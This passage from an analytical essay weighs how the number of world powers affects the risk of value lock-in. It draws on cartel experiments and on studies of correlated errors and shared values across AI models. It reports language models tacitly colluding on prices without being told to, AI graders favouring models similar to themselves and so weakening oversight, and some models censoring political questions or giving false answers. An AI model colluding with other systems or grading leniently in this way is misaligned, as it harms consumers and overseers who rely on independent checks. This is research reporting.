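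Adding judges can also leave each one less time to think. In Arrhenius and Markström's model, a committee has a fixed amount of working time, which one member can use alone or three can divide equally. Competence starts at one half and rises steadily with time. If all members learn at the same rate, the single member does better until there is so much time that everyone becomes infallible. The three have to learn more than twice as fast to gain a temporary advantage, and more than three times as fast to keep it however much time there is. They could learn that fast only by learning from each other. If the world's researchers and computing power are similarly limited, dividing them among powers that do not communicate could leave each power with a worse understanding.

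More communication can also lead a group to the wrong answer, as the philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in models published in 2007 and 2010. In these models, a group of scientists chooses between two treatments without knowing which works better. In each round, everyone tests the treatment they currently favour, then updates on their own results and those of their contacts. If everyone sees all the results, a run of bad luck early on can persuade the whole group to drop the better treatment, and because nobody tests it again, nobody discovers the mistake. When each scientist sees only a few others' results, misleading results spread more slowly, and someone is likely to keep testing the better treatment. Such a group takes longer to agree but is more likely to settle on the better treatment.

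In Zollman's small model, lock-in happens without any coercion. The scientists could change their minds at any time, but they have stopped producing the evidence that would make them do so. This suggests that a few powers should not copy each other's policies too quickly. But Zollman also found that diversity has to end eventually. Scientists with very strong initial opinions could keep testing both treatments in a fully connected group, but if they were both stubborn and poorly connected, they never agreed on the better one. Closed spheres with strong official ideologies look much more like the stubborn, poorly connected group.

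Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reported in 2017 that limited communication helps only when the problem is hard, for example because there are few scientists, little data or only a slight difference between the treatments. A handful of powers facing a difficult moral question might fit that description, though testing a moral view doesn't give clear results as a medical trial does. AI advisers could make early agreement more likely. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, thirty copies of a small language model that debated difficult exam questions produced no more variety of answers than a single copy.

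### How many people with power

Most of these models concern whether a group finds the right answer. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* instead asks how many people would have to hold power for at least one of them to have the right values, and whether that person could then achieve much. It assumes that some moral view is correct, meaning that the paper's author would endorse it after reflection, and that under this view twice the resources do twice as much good.

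The model, which the essay credits to MacAskill, has three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill as much of the universe as possible with many kinds of flourishing beings. "Rivals" want just as much of the universe for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched. "Easygoers" care about the Milky Way and perhaps some nearby galaxies but care little about the rest. When the resources of space are auctioned, easygoers buy what is close to home, and the rest sells cheaply to the bodhisattvas and rivals, who divide it in proportion to their numbers. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future therefore achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value.

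Suppose there are N powerholders, each drawn at random, with probability p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival. (This p is the chance of having the right values, whereas in the redundancy formula p was the chance of fixing an error in place.) The chance of drawing neither type is (1 − p − q)ᴺ, and in that case the distant galaxies achieve nothing. Otherwise the bodhisattvas' expected share is p/(p + q). The expected value of the future is therefore

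p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ]

If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, the expected value with two powerholders is about 0.02% of what is possible. It rises to about 1% with a hundred powerholders, 9% with a thousand and 43% with ten thousand. Adding more cannot raise it above 50%, because rivals are as common as bodhisattvas.

Having more powerholders helps only because the easygoers are willing to give up the distant galaxies. If every powerholder kept an equal share and used it as they liked, the expected share held by bodhisattvas would be one in 10,000 whether there were two powerholders or a million. A larger group would only make the outcome less variable. As with closed spheres, more powers improve the average outcome only if they can learn from one another or trade.

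Forethought guesses the rate of bodhisattvas by multiplying three ranges: 0.1–50% for a strong enough commitment to doing good, 10–50% for reflecting in the right way, and 1–100% for starting with the right intuitions. The result is between one in a million and one in four. If bodhisattvas and rivals each made up a quarter of people, two powerholders would achieve 37.5% of the possible value. If each were one in a million, two would achieve 0.0002%. The model therefore supports the conclusion that two powerholders are too few only if good values of this kind are rare. If rivals are much more common than bodhisattvas, extra powerholders stop helping once N passes about 1/q.

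Forethought also considers how far powerholders would improve one another's values by arguing. According to the essay, most of this benefit would come from moving from one powerholder to between 10 and 100, or from one ideologically uniform group to several. This part of the analysis most favours a world with only a few powers, but it depends on powerholders talking to each other rather than withdrawing among sycophantic AI systems. Some people might also champion a rare value that others would accept if they understood it, which could make it worth having up to about 10,000 powerholders. Beyond that number, at least one would probably have told their AI to look for such insights everywhere. Both figures are the author's judgments and are not based on data.

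Larger groups are also more likely to contain a "destroyer", someone who wants to ruin the future and can do it alone. Suppose each powerholder has probability d of being a destroyer, and a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. The expected value is then p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)ᴺ − (1 − p − q − d)ᴺ]. With p and q still at one in 10,000 and d at one in 100,000, this peaks at about 41% with 15,000 powerholders and falls to 18% with 100,000. Forethought's own estimate of d, which it calls a wild guess, ranges from one in 100 million to one in 10,000. Using that range, it finds that adding powerholders helps until there are about 10,000. It also thinks it rather unlikely that one person could destroy so much.

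The essay's overall estimate of the best number of powerholders is 10,000 to a million. Its guess is that the true figure is higher, because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who seize it. All these numbers assume that powerholders differ as much as two randomly chosen living people do. Members of a group small enough to seize power together would probably be much more alike, so the number of powerholders overstates diversity most in small groups.

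### Paying for what everyone values a little

The auction works badly if nearly everyone wants unlimited resources for some purpose of their own. More powerholders can still help if they also share a weaker preference for a moral public good. This is something that many people want for moral reasons but few would pay for alone, such as an end to poverty in distant countries.

Suppose each person values a unit of spending on a private project at 1 and a unit of spending on the shared good at m, where m is much smaller than 1. If all N people agree to move one unit from private projects to the shared good, each person gives up something worth 1 to them and gets N shared units worth mN. The agreement is worthwhile only if mN is at least 1, so N ≥ 1/m. If people value their own projects a thousand times as much as the shared good, the agreement needs at least a thousand participants. With only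 two powerholders, each would have to value the shared good at least half as much as their own projects, and with five, at least a fifth as much.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) shows why having many independent powers is not enough by itself. In its example, the world has $100 trillion and 10 billion people, who each value a shared good very weakly. If one person owns everything, they spend $400 on ordinary needs and the rest on simulated copies of themselves. If everyone has an equal share but acts alone, they spend $96 trillion on copies of themselves and nothing on the shared good. If they coordinate, they spend $99 trillion on the shared good. But each person would prefer that the others pay, and according to the essay, it is uncertain whether even very advanced AI could arrange voluntary contracts that prevent this free-riding. Its preferred solution is to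 distribute power widely and have a government that can tax.

In that example, the shared good gets no funding unless at least five billion people take part, so two poles of five billion that did not coordinate would each only just reach the threshold. With less extreme preferences, dividing humanity into two poles would lose little, provided each pole shared power widely internally. Forethought guesses that m lies between one in a million and one, so it sees gains from increasing the number of powerholders up to a million. Under some other plausible preferences, distributing power more widely would not increase spending on shared goods and could reduce it.

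### What trade offers and what threats take away

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the general case for moral trade in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, one of the essays in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). They ask whether the future could be at least half as good as the best feasible one if only a minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, cared about the right things. Trade might make this possible because people with different moral views often want different resources. If most people were content with a Milky Way full of flourishing humans and a small group of utilitarians wanted the other galaxies, both could get almost everything they wanted. People with different views can also share a project. For example, those who value only pleasure and those who value mainly wisdom might together create a society that is both very happy and very wise.

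Two sides gain less from bargaining when each wants as much as possible of something highly specific. Two religions that agree on the importance of worship but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. Shared projects can also only double what each of two parties would achieve alone, even if each gets nearly everything it wants from both halves of the universe. If very few people hold power, there may be nobody among them to bargain for the right view.

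Bargaining also creates an opportunity for threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Bob loses whether he gives in or refuses. Those with the right values may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. If bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, threats carried out with only a small fraction of the world's resources could cancel most of the value of the future.

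MacAskill and Moorhouse are optimistic about trade in the presence of threats only on a fairly narrow set of moral views, where value has an upper limit, good and bad things count in a single total, and bad things do not weigh much more than good ones. If society could prevent threats, they would be optimistic on all views except those where value keeps growing in proportion to resources. They say they have not studied threats closely, and they doubt that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. They also do not estimate how the danger changes with the number of powers. Threats can arise between any two powers, so there is one possible pair with two powers and ten with five, but a single pair is enough to be dangerous if both sides have great destructive capacity.

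### Poles and powerholders

In Forethought's formulas, N is the number of people whose values affect how society uses its resources, while n in the redundancy formula is the number of units that can resist the others. A world with two poles may have millions of powerholders if voters, owners, courts and legislatures in both have a real say, or only two if each pole has an absolute ruler. If bodhisattvas and rivals each occur at a rate of one in 10,000, two poles with 5,000 powerholders each would produce an expected 43% of the possible value, compared with 0.1% for ten poles with one absolute ruler each.

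Powerholders inside a pole count for this purpose only if they can act on their values. Someone in a permanent minority may have a vote but nothing to trade, and a majority could ban what that person cares about most. Shared upbringing also matters because it can give people the same values. If 10,000 powerholders belonged to 100 groups and everyone in a group had identical values, they would do no better in the model than 100 people, who could expect about 1%.

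Giving a million people a say in a single world government does not substitute for a second independent power, because a dissident would still have nowhere to flee. With two powers, each under a single ruler, a dissident could flee from one to the other, but only two people's values would decide what became of the dissident's ideas.

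## Laboratory experiments on collusion and diversity in small groups

Collusion is one way several powers could fail together, and economists have studied it in the laboratory since the late 1950s. Participants run imaginary companies and can either compete for customers or keep prices high and share the profit. Other experiments test whether groups that are partly cut off from each other find solutions that well-connected groups miss.

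### When sharing beats cheating

Suppose n equal companies sell the same product and every customer buys from the cheapest. If they all charge the monopoly price, they split a monopoly profit of 1 per round, so each earns 1/n. A company that charges slightly less takes nearly the whole profit for one round. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again.

Let the discount factor δ be the value of a unit of profit in the next round compared with one now. It is lower if companies are impatient or if there may not be a next round. Sharing forever is worth

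1/n + δ/n + δ²/n + … = 1 / (n(1 − δ))

Cheating is worth 1, so sharing is at least as good when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

To sustain collusion, two companies need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and five need 0.8. Collusion gets harder with more companies because each company's share shrinks while the reward for cheating stays the same.

Meeting this condition makes collusion possible but not certain, because competing in every round is also stable. Martinez Martinez and Normann therefore distinguish two ways a larger group could hurt cooperation. It could make cooperation unsustainable, or leave it sustainable but too risky for anyone to try.

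The condition also assumes that the others respond immediately. If they take k rounds to notice and react, the cheater keeps the whole profit for k rounds and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n, so slower monitoring makes collusion harder to sustain. With a delay of five rounds, two companies need a discount factor of at least 0.87, and five need at least 0.96.

Collusion also depends on how long companies punish cheating. A price war also hurts the companies that start it, so they may want to end it early. If they go back to sharing after T rounds, the condition becomes 1 + δ + … + δᵀ ≥ n. Two companies can deter cheating with a two-round price war if δ is at least 0.62. Five companies need a war of at least five rounds, and a five-round war works only if δ is at least about 0.93.

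Finally, newcomers can undercut colluding companies. If a newcomer has a 20% chance of ending the arrangement each round, a discount factor of 0.9 effectively falls to 0.72, which is high enough to sustain collusion among three companies but not four. Colluders therefore have a reason to keep newcomers out, much as the nuclear powers tried to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

### Two companies, three companies, four companies

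In *Two are Few and Four are Many* (2001 working paper, published in a journal in 2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two to five companies. Participants chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. The researchers compared the results with the Nash equilibrium, in which each company does the best it can given what the others do. Pairs colluded to some extent, and groups of three produced about the Nash amount. Groups of four or five never colluded and often produced more than the Nash amount.

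*Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* (Horstmann, 2016) puts these results on a common scale, where 0% is the Nash profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. Pairs of companies averaged 60%, groups of three about 0%, groups of four 7% and groups of five −27%. There were only six to eight markets of each size, so the small difference between groups of three and four could easily be due to chance.

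Later work confirmed that two companies collude more than three, but the comparison between three and four is less settled. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined a review of past experiments with two new ones, which had 368 participants, and found that collusion fell with each step from two to three to four. An earlier version of this work, in Horstmann's dissertation, had found no statistically reliable difference between three and four after allowing for the different Nash predictions. In the dissertation's price-setting experiment, pairs set prices 83% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, compared with 61% for groups of three and 43% for groups of four. So even groups of four colluded a good deal when participants saw every rival's price and profit after each round and their products were not identical.

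Most of these experiments lasted a few dozen rounds, which may be too short for collusion to develop. Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran theirs for 1,200. For the first 50 rounds the companies competed as fiercely as in earlier studies, but then output began to fall. Pairs eventually colluded almost completely, and groups of three colluded substantially on average. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth got the same result for pairs, but none of their groups of four colluded permanently. Governments deal with each other for decades, so the longer experiments are probably the better guide. They suggest that a third power could offer less protection than the short experiments imply.

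### The number or the incentives

Smaller groups might collude more because fewer people find it easier to coordinate, or because each of them has less reason to cheat. A more general version of the condition helps to separate these explanations. If C is what a company earns by keeping to the arrangement, D what it earns in the round when it cheats, and N what it earns per round afterwards, collusion can last when

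δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

In the price-setting example, C is 1/n, D is 1 and N is 0, which gives 1 − 1/n again.

In *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022) varied the number of companies while keeping the incentives to collude the same. They did this by adjusting how strongly each company's output affected the others' prices. The minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion was then about 0.61 for two, three or four companies, whereas in the standard version of the experiment it was about 0.53 for two and 0.61 for four. They also changed the range of choices so that the collusive one would not be a conspicuous round number.

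In the standard version, pairs colluded more than larger groups, as usual. In the new version, the number of companies had no effect on average output or profit. Smaller groups varied more, however, with more of their choices counting as collusive and more as competitive. This suggests that the number of rivals matters mainly because it usually changes how much each gains by abandoning collusion. But the experiment had no more than four companies and lasted only 20 rounds, so coordination might still be harder in larger groups or take longer to break down.

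### When rivals can talk

*Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) tested how communication affects collusion. In groups of two, four, six or eight, 168 students played companies and set prices from 0 to 100. The company with the lowest price won all 300 simulated customers, and production cost nothing. Most groups played first in silence and then with a minute of typed chat before each round. Promises in the chat were not binding. Each phase had at least 20 rounds, after which the chance of another round was five in six.

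| Companies | Minimum discount factor | Average selling price in silence | Average selling price with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

With the chance of another round (about 0.83) as the discount factor, four companies could have colluded without talking, but they hardly did. Once they could talk, their prices came close to the monopoly level, although the incentive to cheat was the same. Eight companies that talked kept prices slightly higher than two that didn't.

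The effect continued after the conversation ended. Six groups of four could chat in the first phase but not in the second, and their average price in the silent phase was 67 instead of 6. Practice does not explain this, because groups that played two silent phases averaged under 6 in both. If governments behaved similarly, a period of close cooperation could leave them colluding long after the meetings stopped.

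Talking was much less effective at repairing a broken agreement. Larger groups can evidently reach one but have trouble restoring it. When the price had dropped below 99, pairs had a 19% chance of getting it back to 100 in the next round, compared with 9% for groups of four and 1% for groups of eight.

Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, ran a similar comparison in which two, four or six companies chose quantities. When companies couldn't talk, two colluded more easily than larger groups, but the number of companies made no significant difference once they could talk. Davies and Olczak (2008) found that the European Commission, when judging mergers, had mostly expected tacit collusion where two companies of similar size would remain. Yet prosecuted cartels had six members on average, and these were often very unequal in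 size. The experiment may explain this difference, since two companies may be able to collude without a secret meeting that prosecutors could discover. For the same reason, a lack of treaties between two AI powers would not show that they were competing.

Companies can also collude by dividing up markets, which resembles governments dividing the world into spheres of influence. *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thoni, 2020) studied this in a laboratory. Giving companies verifiable information about past behaviour raised prices only slightly, while letting them exchange unverifiable statements about their intentions raised prices substantially. Monitoring may therefore be of little use until rivals have worked out what they expect of each other.

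Collusion also depends on who makes the decisions. *Institutional Authority and Collusion* (Sonntag and Zizzo, 2014) had participants act as managers who received informal nudges from an authority. When the managers were deferential, the nudges increased collusion among four companies as well as two. Obedient AI systems inside governments might also increase collusion, because an official who wanted to compete could no longer quietly ignore an agreement to collude.

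### Pricing software

Software can learn to charge high prices without communicating. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three other economists simulated markets in which programs set the prices. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps an estimate of how profitable each price is, and nobody instructed them to collude. On a scale from the competitive profit (0%) to the monopoly profit (100%), two programs reached 85%, three reached 64% and four reached 56%. When the economists forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut its price too, and both then gradually raised their prices again.

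As groups grew, collusion thus declined more slowly among these programs than among the silent students in Exeter. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, in a market that barely changed. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes showed in 2022 that the learning method also matters. Programs that calculated what they would have earned at other prices ended up setting prices much closer to competitive levels.

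Language models need far less practice than earlier pricing algorithms to keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds. Each was given the history of its market and told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Both charged more than the competitive price. They charged less when the instruction pointed out that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, but still more than the competitive price. Their written plans often included avoiding price wars. Since both sellers used the same model, shared habits may explain some of the effect, in addition to any expectation of retaliation.

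These results make it plausible that AI advisers could lead governments into a tacit arrangement that no official had proposed. They are weaker evidence about how stable that arrangement would be, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and setting a price is much simpler than setting foreign policy.

AI advisers could also respond to rivals much faster than people do. In theory, this should make collusion easier to sustain, because a cheater would profit for less time. In Horstmann's experiment with 240 students, some chose prices or quantities in rounds, while others could change them at any moment. Contrary to his hypothesis and some earlier experiments, the students who could react at any moment colluded 9 to 11 percentage points less. Faster reactions may therefore not make AI powers more likely to collude.

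### What separation preserves

Rivals that communicate less may also preserve a wider range of ideas. Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone tested this in *Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups* (2008). Participants guessed numbers, received a score for each guess, and saw the guesses and scores of their neighbours in a network. Networks with long-distance links did best on problems that needed little exploration, because good answers spread quickly, while networks of local clusters did best on problems that needed broad exploration. Participants also tended to settle on the same answer even when another was equally good, so groups lost some diversity without getting better answers.

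Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd used a task with more steps in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation Within Groups* (2016). Participants mixed ingredients to develop a virtual medicine, and the best results required combining discoveries from different lines of development. In fully connected groups, people copied whoever was doing best and soon abandoned the other lines. Partly connected groups of the same size kept exploring more lines, and some produced complex medicines that no fully connected group found.

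In both experiments the groups stayed in contact. If the subgroups in Derex and Boyd's study had been fully isolated, they could have preserved different discoveries but never combined them. Simulations that Derex, Charles Perreault and Boyd published in 2018 suggest that an intermediate amount of separation is best, and closed spheres would be far more separated than that.

The advantage of partial separation is also less certain than these studies suggest. In 2012 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 search for the best location on a virtual map. The well-connected groups did better, even though the problem had features that should have favoured slow communication. In Zollman's model of scientists, too, limited communication helped only under certain conditions.

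People in these experiments copied the leader because they could see who was ahead. Governments have no score that shows who is ahead on moral questions. They might therefore copy each other less, which would preserve diversity, or they might copy only what made a rival rich or strong.

### From prices to political power

Colluding AI powers would be protecting their rule, which they would not have to split the way a cartel splits profit. A fourth company joining a cartel leaves less for each of the first three, whereas a fourth ruler joining a pact to return dissidents leaves the first three no less secure at home and may make them more so. In the general condition, C would therefore not fall as n rises, so the minimum discount factor might not rise either. This makes the experiment by Hanaki and Masiliūnas a closer parallel than the one by Fonseca and Normann, and moving from two powers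 to five might do less to prevent collusion than the price experiments suggest. Extra powers would still help if a power gained more from breaking the pact when it had more rivals to harm, or if one of the extra powers refused to join.

The consequences of a breakdown also differ, since a company that cheats faces a price war, while a government that cheats may face armed conflict. If N were −1 instead of 0 in the price-setting example, five powers would need a discount factor of only 0.4 to sustain collusion, which is lower than what two companies normally need. But if breaking the pact gave a government a permanent lead in AI, the others could no longer punish it, so even a very patient government might cheat. Collusion would then fail, and the result could be a singleton.

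Governments also care about relative gains, because a rival that gains more now may be able to threaten them later. In Hanaki and Masiliūnas's four-company market, colluding companies would each produce 10 units and earn 530 points a round. If each cared only about earning more than the others, each would produce 20 units and earn 130 points. Concern about relative gains is therefore a serious obstacle to a joint limit on AI development, which could leave one side behind. It is probably a smaller obstacle to a promise not to shelter each other's dissidents, because keeping that promise would not make either government much weaker relative to the other.

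Inequality between the powers should make a tacit arrangement harder. The United States and China, for instance, have very unequal computing power and would have to agree on what counts as a fair share. Open negotiation could help them agree, as the unequal cartels in Davies and Olczak's sample suggest.

Four companies mostly kept the promises they made in the Exeter chat even though no court enforced them, so great powers might also keep a bargain that no court can enforce. Talking allowed larger groups to collude, and governments can talk through embassies and summits without being fined by an antitrust authority, while companies often have to collude in silence.

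Participants in these experiments usually saw their rivals' choices after every round, but how well AI powers could monitor each other would depend on what they had agreed. A government can see whether a rival has taken in an exile or started broadcasting criticism across the border, but it may not know what the rival's AI developers are training. Pacts to suppress dissent would therefore be easier to police than limits on AI.

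The customers in these experiments had no response to high prices except to pay them, and in Exeter a computer program simulated the customers. Citizens can protest, emigrate or support a challenger, and any of these could end an arrangement between rulers even if every ruler wanted to keep it.

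## Whether leading AI models share errors and values

Powers can make the same mistakes without any agreement between them if their officials and citizens rely on AI models that share the same errors. This route to joint lock-in is the easiest to measure because researchers can ask models from rival companies and countries the same questions.

### When every model is wrong

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.7. On 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (about 5%), every model was wrong. The rate was 8% on programming tasks and 13% on graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options.

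Researchers usually report how strongly errors correlate between pairs of models, but this can miss the risk that all of them fail together. If three models are each wrong half the time and no two are correlated, the pairwise figures are consistent with several rates of joint failure. All three fail together 12.5% of the time if their errors are fully independent, 25% of the time if either exactly one or all three fail on each question, and never if either none or exactly two fail on each question. In Chen's mathematics test, the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on about 2% of problems. The actual rate was roughly 2.5 times as high, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. Chen attributes the excess to questions that make every model fail at once, much like the common cause c in the redundancy formula.

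Seventeen problems are not many, and errors in the answer key could account for some of them. The models may also have given different wrong answers. Still, adding a model to the pool cannot raise the rate at which all of them fail, so 5% is high for a pool of 67.

Switching to a rival company's model may not help much either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini models judged which of two answers was better. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Together, the six models provided less evidence than two independent judges would have. Their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The open-weight models were less accurate, but a government that already used one frontier model might learn more from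 adding one of them than from adding a second frontier model.

Forecasting is closer to what governments would want from an adviser. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

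### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two models can both get a question wrong but choose different wrong answers. Many studies therefore look only at questions that both models get wrong, and count how often they choose the same wrong answer. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models that err at random will match one time in three.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, where 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. The average agreement there was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed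 more often than expected by chance.

One in three is too low a baseline when one wrong option is more tempting than the others. If 60% of wrong answers go to one option and 20% to each of the other two, two independent models that are both wrong will match 44% of the time (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²). Models may also favor an option because of its position, as *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) points out. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) deals with this by estimating the chance rate for each pair from how often the remaining models give matching wrong answers.

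This correction matters for explaining why models make the same errors, but less for joint lock-in, because a mistake that everyone is prone to make is still shared. It does affect how much of the shared error to attribute to AI. If human advisers would have made the same mistake, relying on models has not made the powers less independent.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that also allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. The measure is

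(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. The calculation also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so that a near tie does not count as a firm choice.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. Kim and colleagues found the same trend after controlling for other factors. In their Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. In their Helm data, sharing a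 developer added only 2 points, while accuracy mattered more.

These similarities could weaken any arrangement in which one power's AI checks another's. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others and found that the graders gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even at equal accuracy. An inspector's model may approve another system's mistakes if it tends to make the same ones.

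### Why rivals might choose the same adviser

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021 with a model of two employers hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each can use its own evaluator or a more accurate shared algorithm. Each may do better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the total quality of their hires can be lower than if both had kept their own evaluators. When both use the same ranking, the employer that hires second gets no independent judgment of the candidates the first passed over.

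Suppose two governments have separate advisers who are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of each other. If both governments switch to the same AI model, which is wrong 10% of the time, each halves its error rate, but the chance that both are wrong at once rises from 4% to 10%. Neither has any reason to switch back unless it values the other's independence.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 companies each chose a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 companies, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the companies had ranked applicants at random. Some of that gap is harmless, because companies that judge well will agree about unsuitable applicants. But a good applicant whom the models undervalue would also get no interviews, and an unpopular idea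 could likewise be rejected everywhere if AI systems screen it in every country.

Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that the danger is smaller than critics suppose. Their *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines hiring, lending and criminal justice, and concludes that the common objections to monoculture fail and the remaining ones are not decisive. They doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to be rejected by every institution. This is reassuring about ordinary institutions, where a regulator or court can usually notice and replace a bad tool, but less so if every major power shares a mistake, since there may be nobody outside to notice it.

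Rivals that try to avoid each other's errors may not succeed. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Ballestero and colleagues found that language models kept making similar choices in games that rewarded players for choosing differently, while people adapted. This similarity isn't inevitable. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks allow equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, but that standard training rarely produces this variety unless developers aim for it.

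### Judging what matters

Political judgment often depends on what someone notices, and there is no answer key for that. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, asked 18 models from American, Chinese and French companies to rank the sentences in 120 web documents by importance. They compared the rankings with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. In a typical document of 70 sentences, where each reader or model picks 14, two readers shared about 4 choices, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared almost 9.

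Part of this overlap arises because both people and models favour sentences in certain positions. The researchers therefore subtracted the overlap that position and length would produce, and expressed the rest as a share of the sentences chosen:

| Pair | Agreement beyond position and length |
|---|---|
| Two readers | 0.040 |
| Two models from 2024 | 0.056 |
| Two models from the same country | 0.090 |
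| Two models from different countries | 0.095 |
| Two models from 2026 | 0.178 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| GPT-5.4 and a second run of itself | 0.272 |

The figures for groups of models are medians. Models from the same country were not visibly more alike than models from different countries, but newer models were much more alike than older ones. The comparison with people is less certain, because the models were given instructions and the readers were not. The study also trimmed the models' lists and the readers' lists differently. Trimming them the same way halved the gap between models and readers.

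In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues argued that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, including creative ones. In their main example, responses to a request for a metaphor about time fell into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reanalysed that example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) and found that the responses did not collapse into two clusters. They also objected that the original study compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which makes almost any set of answers look uniform. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. Some of the sameness may therefore be a default that users could change.

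### Shared values in general, different ones in particular

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found near-total agreement in the values expressed by ten frontier models. The models chose between courses of action in 3,000 everyday dilemmas, and the researchers recorded which of ten basic values each choice expressed. The resulting profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models, regardless of where they came from. But the average profile of 47 human participants also correlated with the models' at 0.99, so the result can hardly show that AI models are unusually uniform. The ten categories may be too broad to capture the disagreements that divide societies.

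*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and estimated from the answers how much each model valued each outcome. Larger models had more similar values, which the paper calls "utility convergence". If this continues, the governments with the most powerful models would be getting advice from the systems with the most similar preferences. However, a preference in a forced choice may depend on the wording of the question, so it is weaker evidence than a consistent pattern of action would be.

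Models do differ when the questions concern particular politicians. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues had models describe a large number of political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then identified the moral judgments in the descriptions. These judgments differed between models from different regions, and between languages for the same model. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models made for foreign users differed from those made for domestic users.

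These results are compatible, because two governments can both value security and fairness and still disagree about whether a particular protester is a hero or a criminal, and judgments like that decide who goes to prison. The models could therefore agree on broad values and still recommend different policies.

### Where a government controls the answer

The clearest differences between countries concern topics that a government censors. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, normally in 100 separate conversations each. In Chinese, the four Chinese models refused at these rates:

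- BaiChuan: 60%
- DeepSeek: 36%
- Ernie Bot: 32%
- ChatGLM: 10%

No model from outside China refused more than 3% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers and some plainly false ones. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

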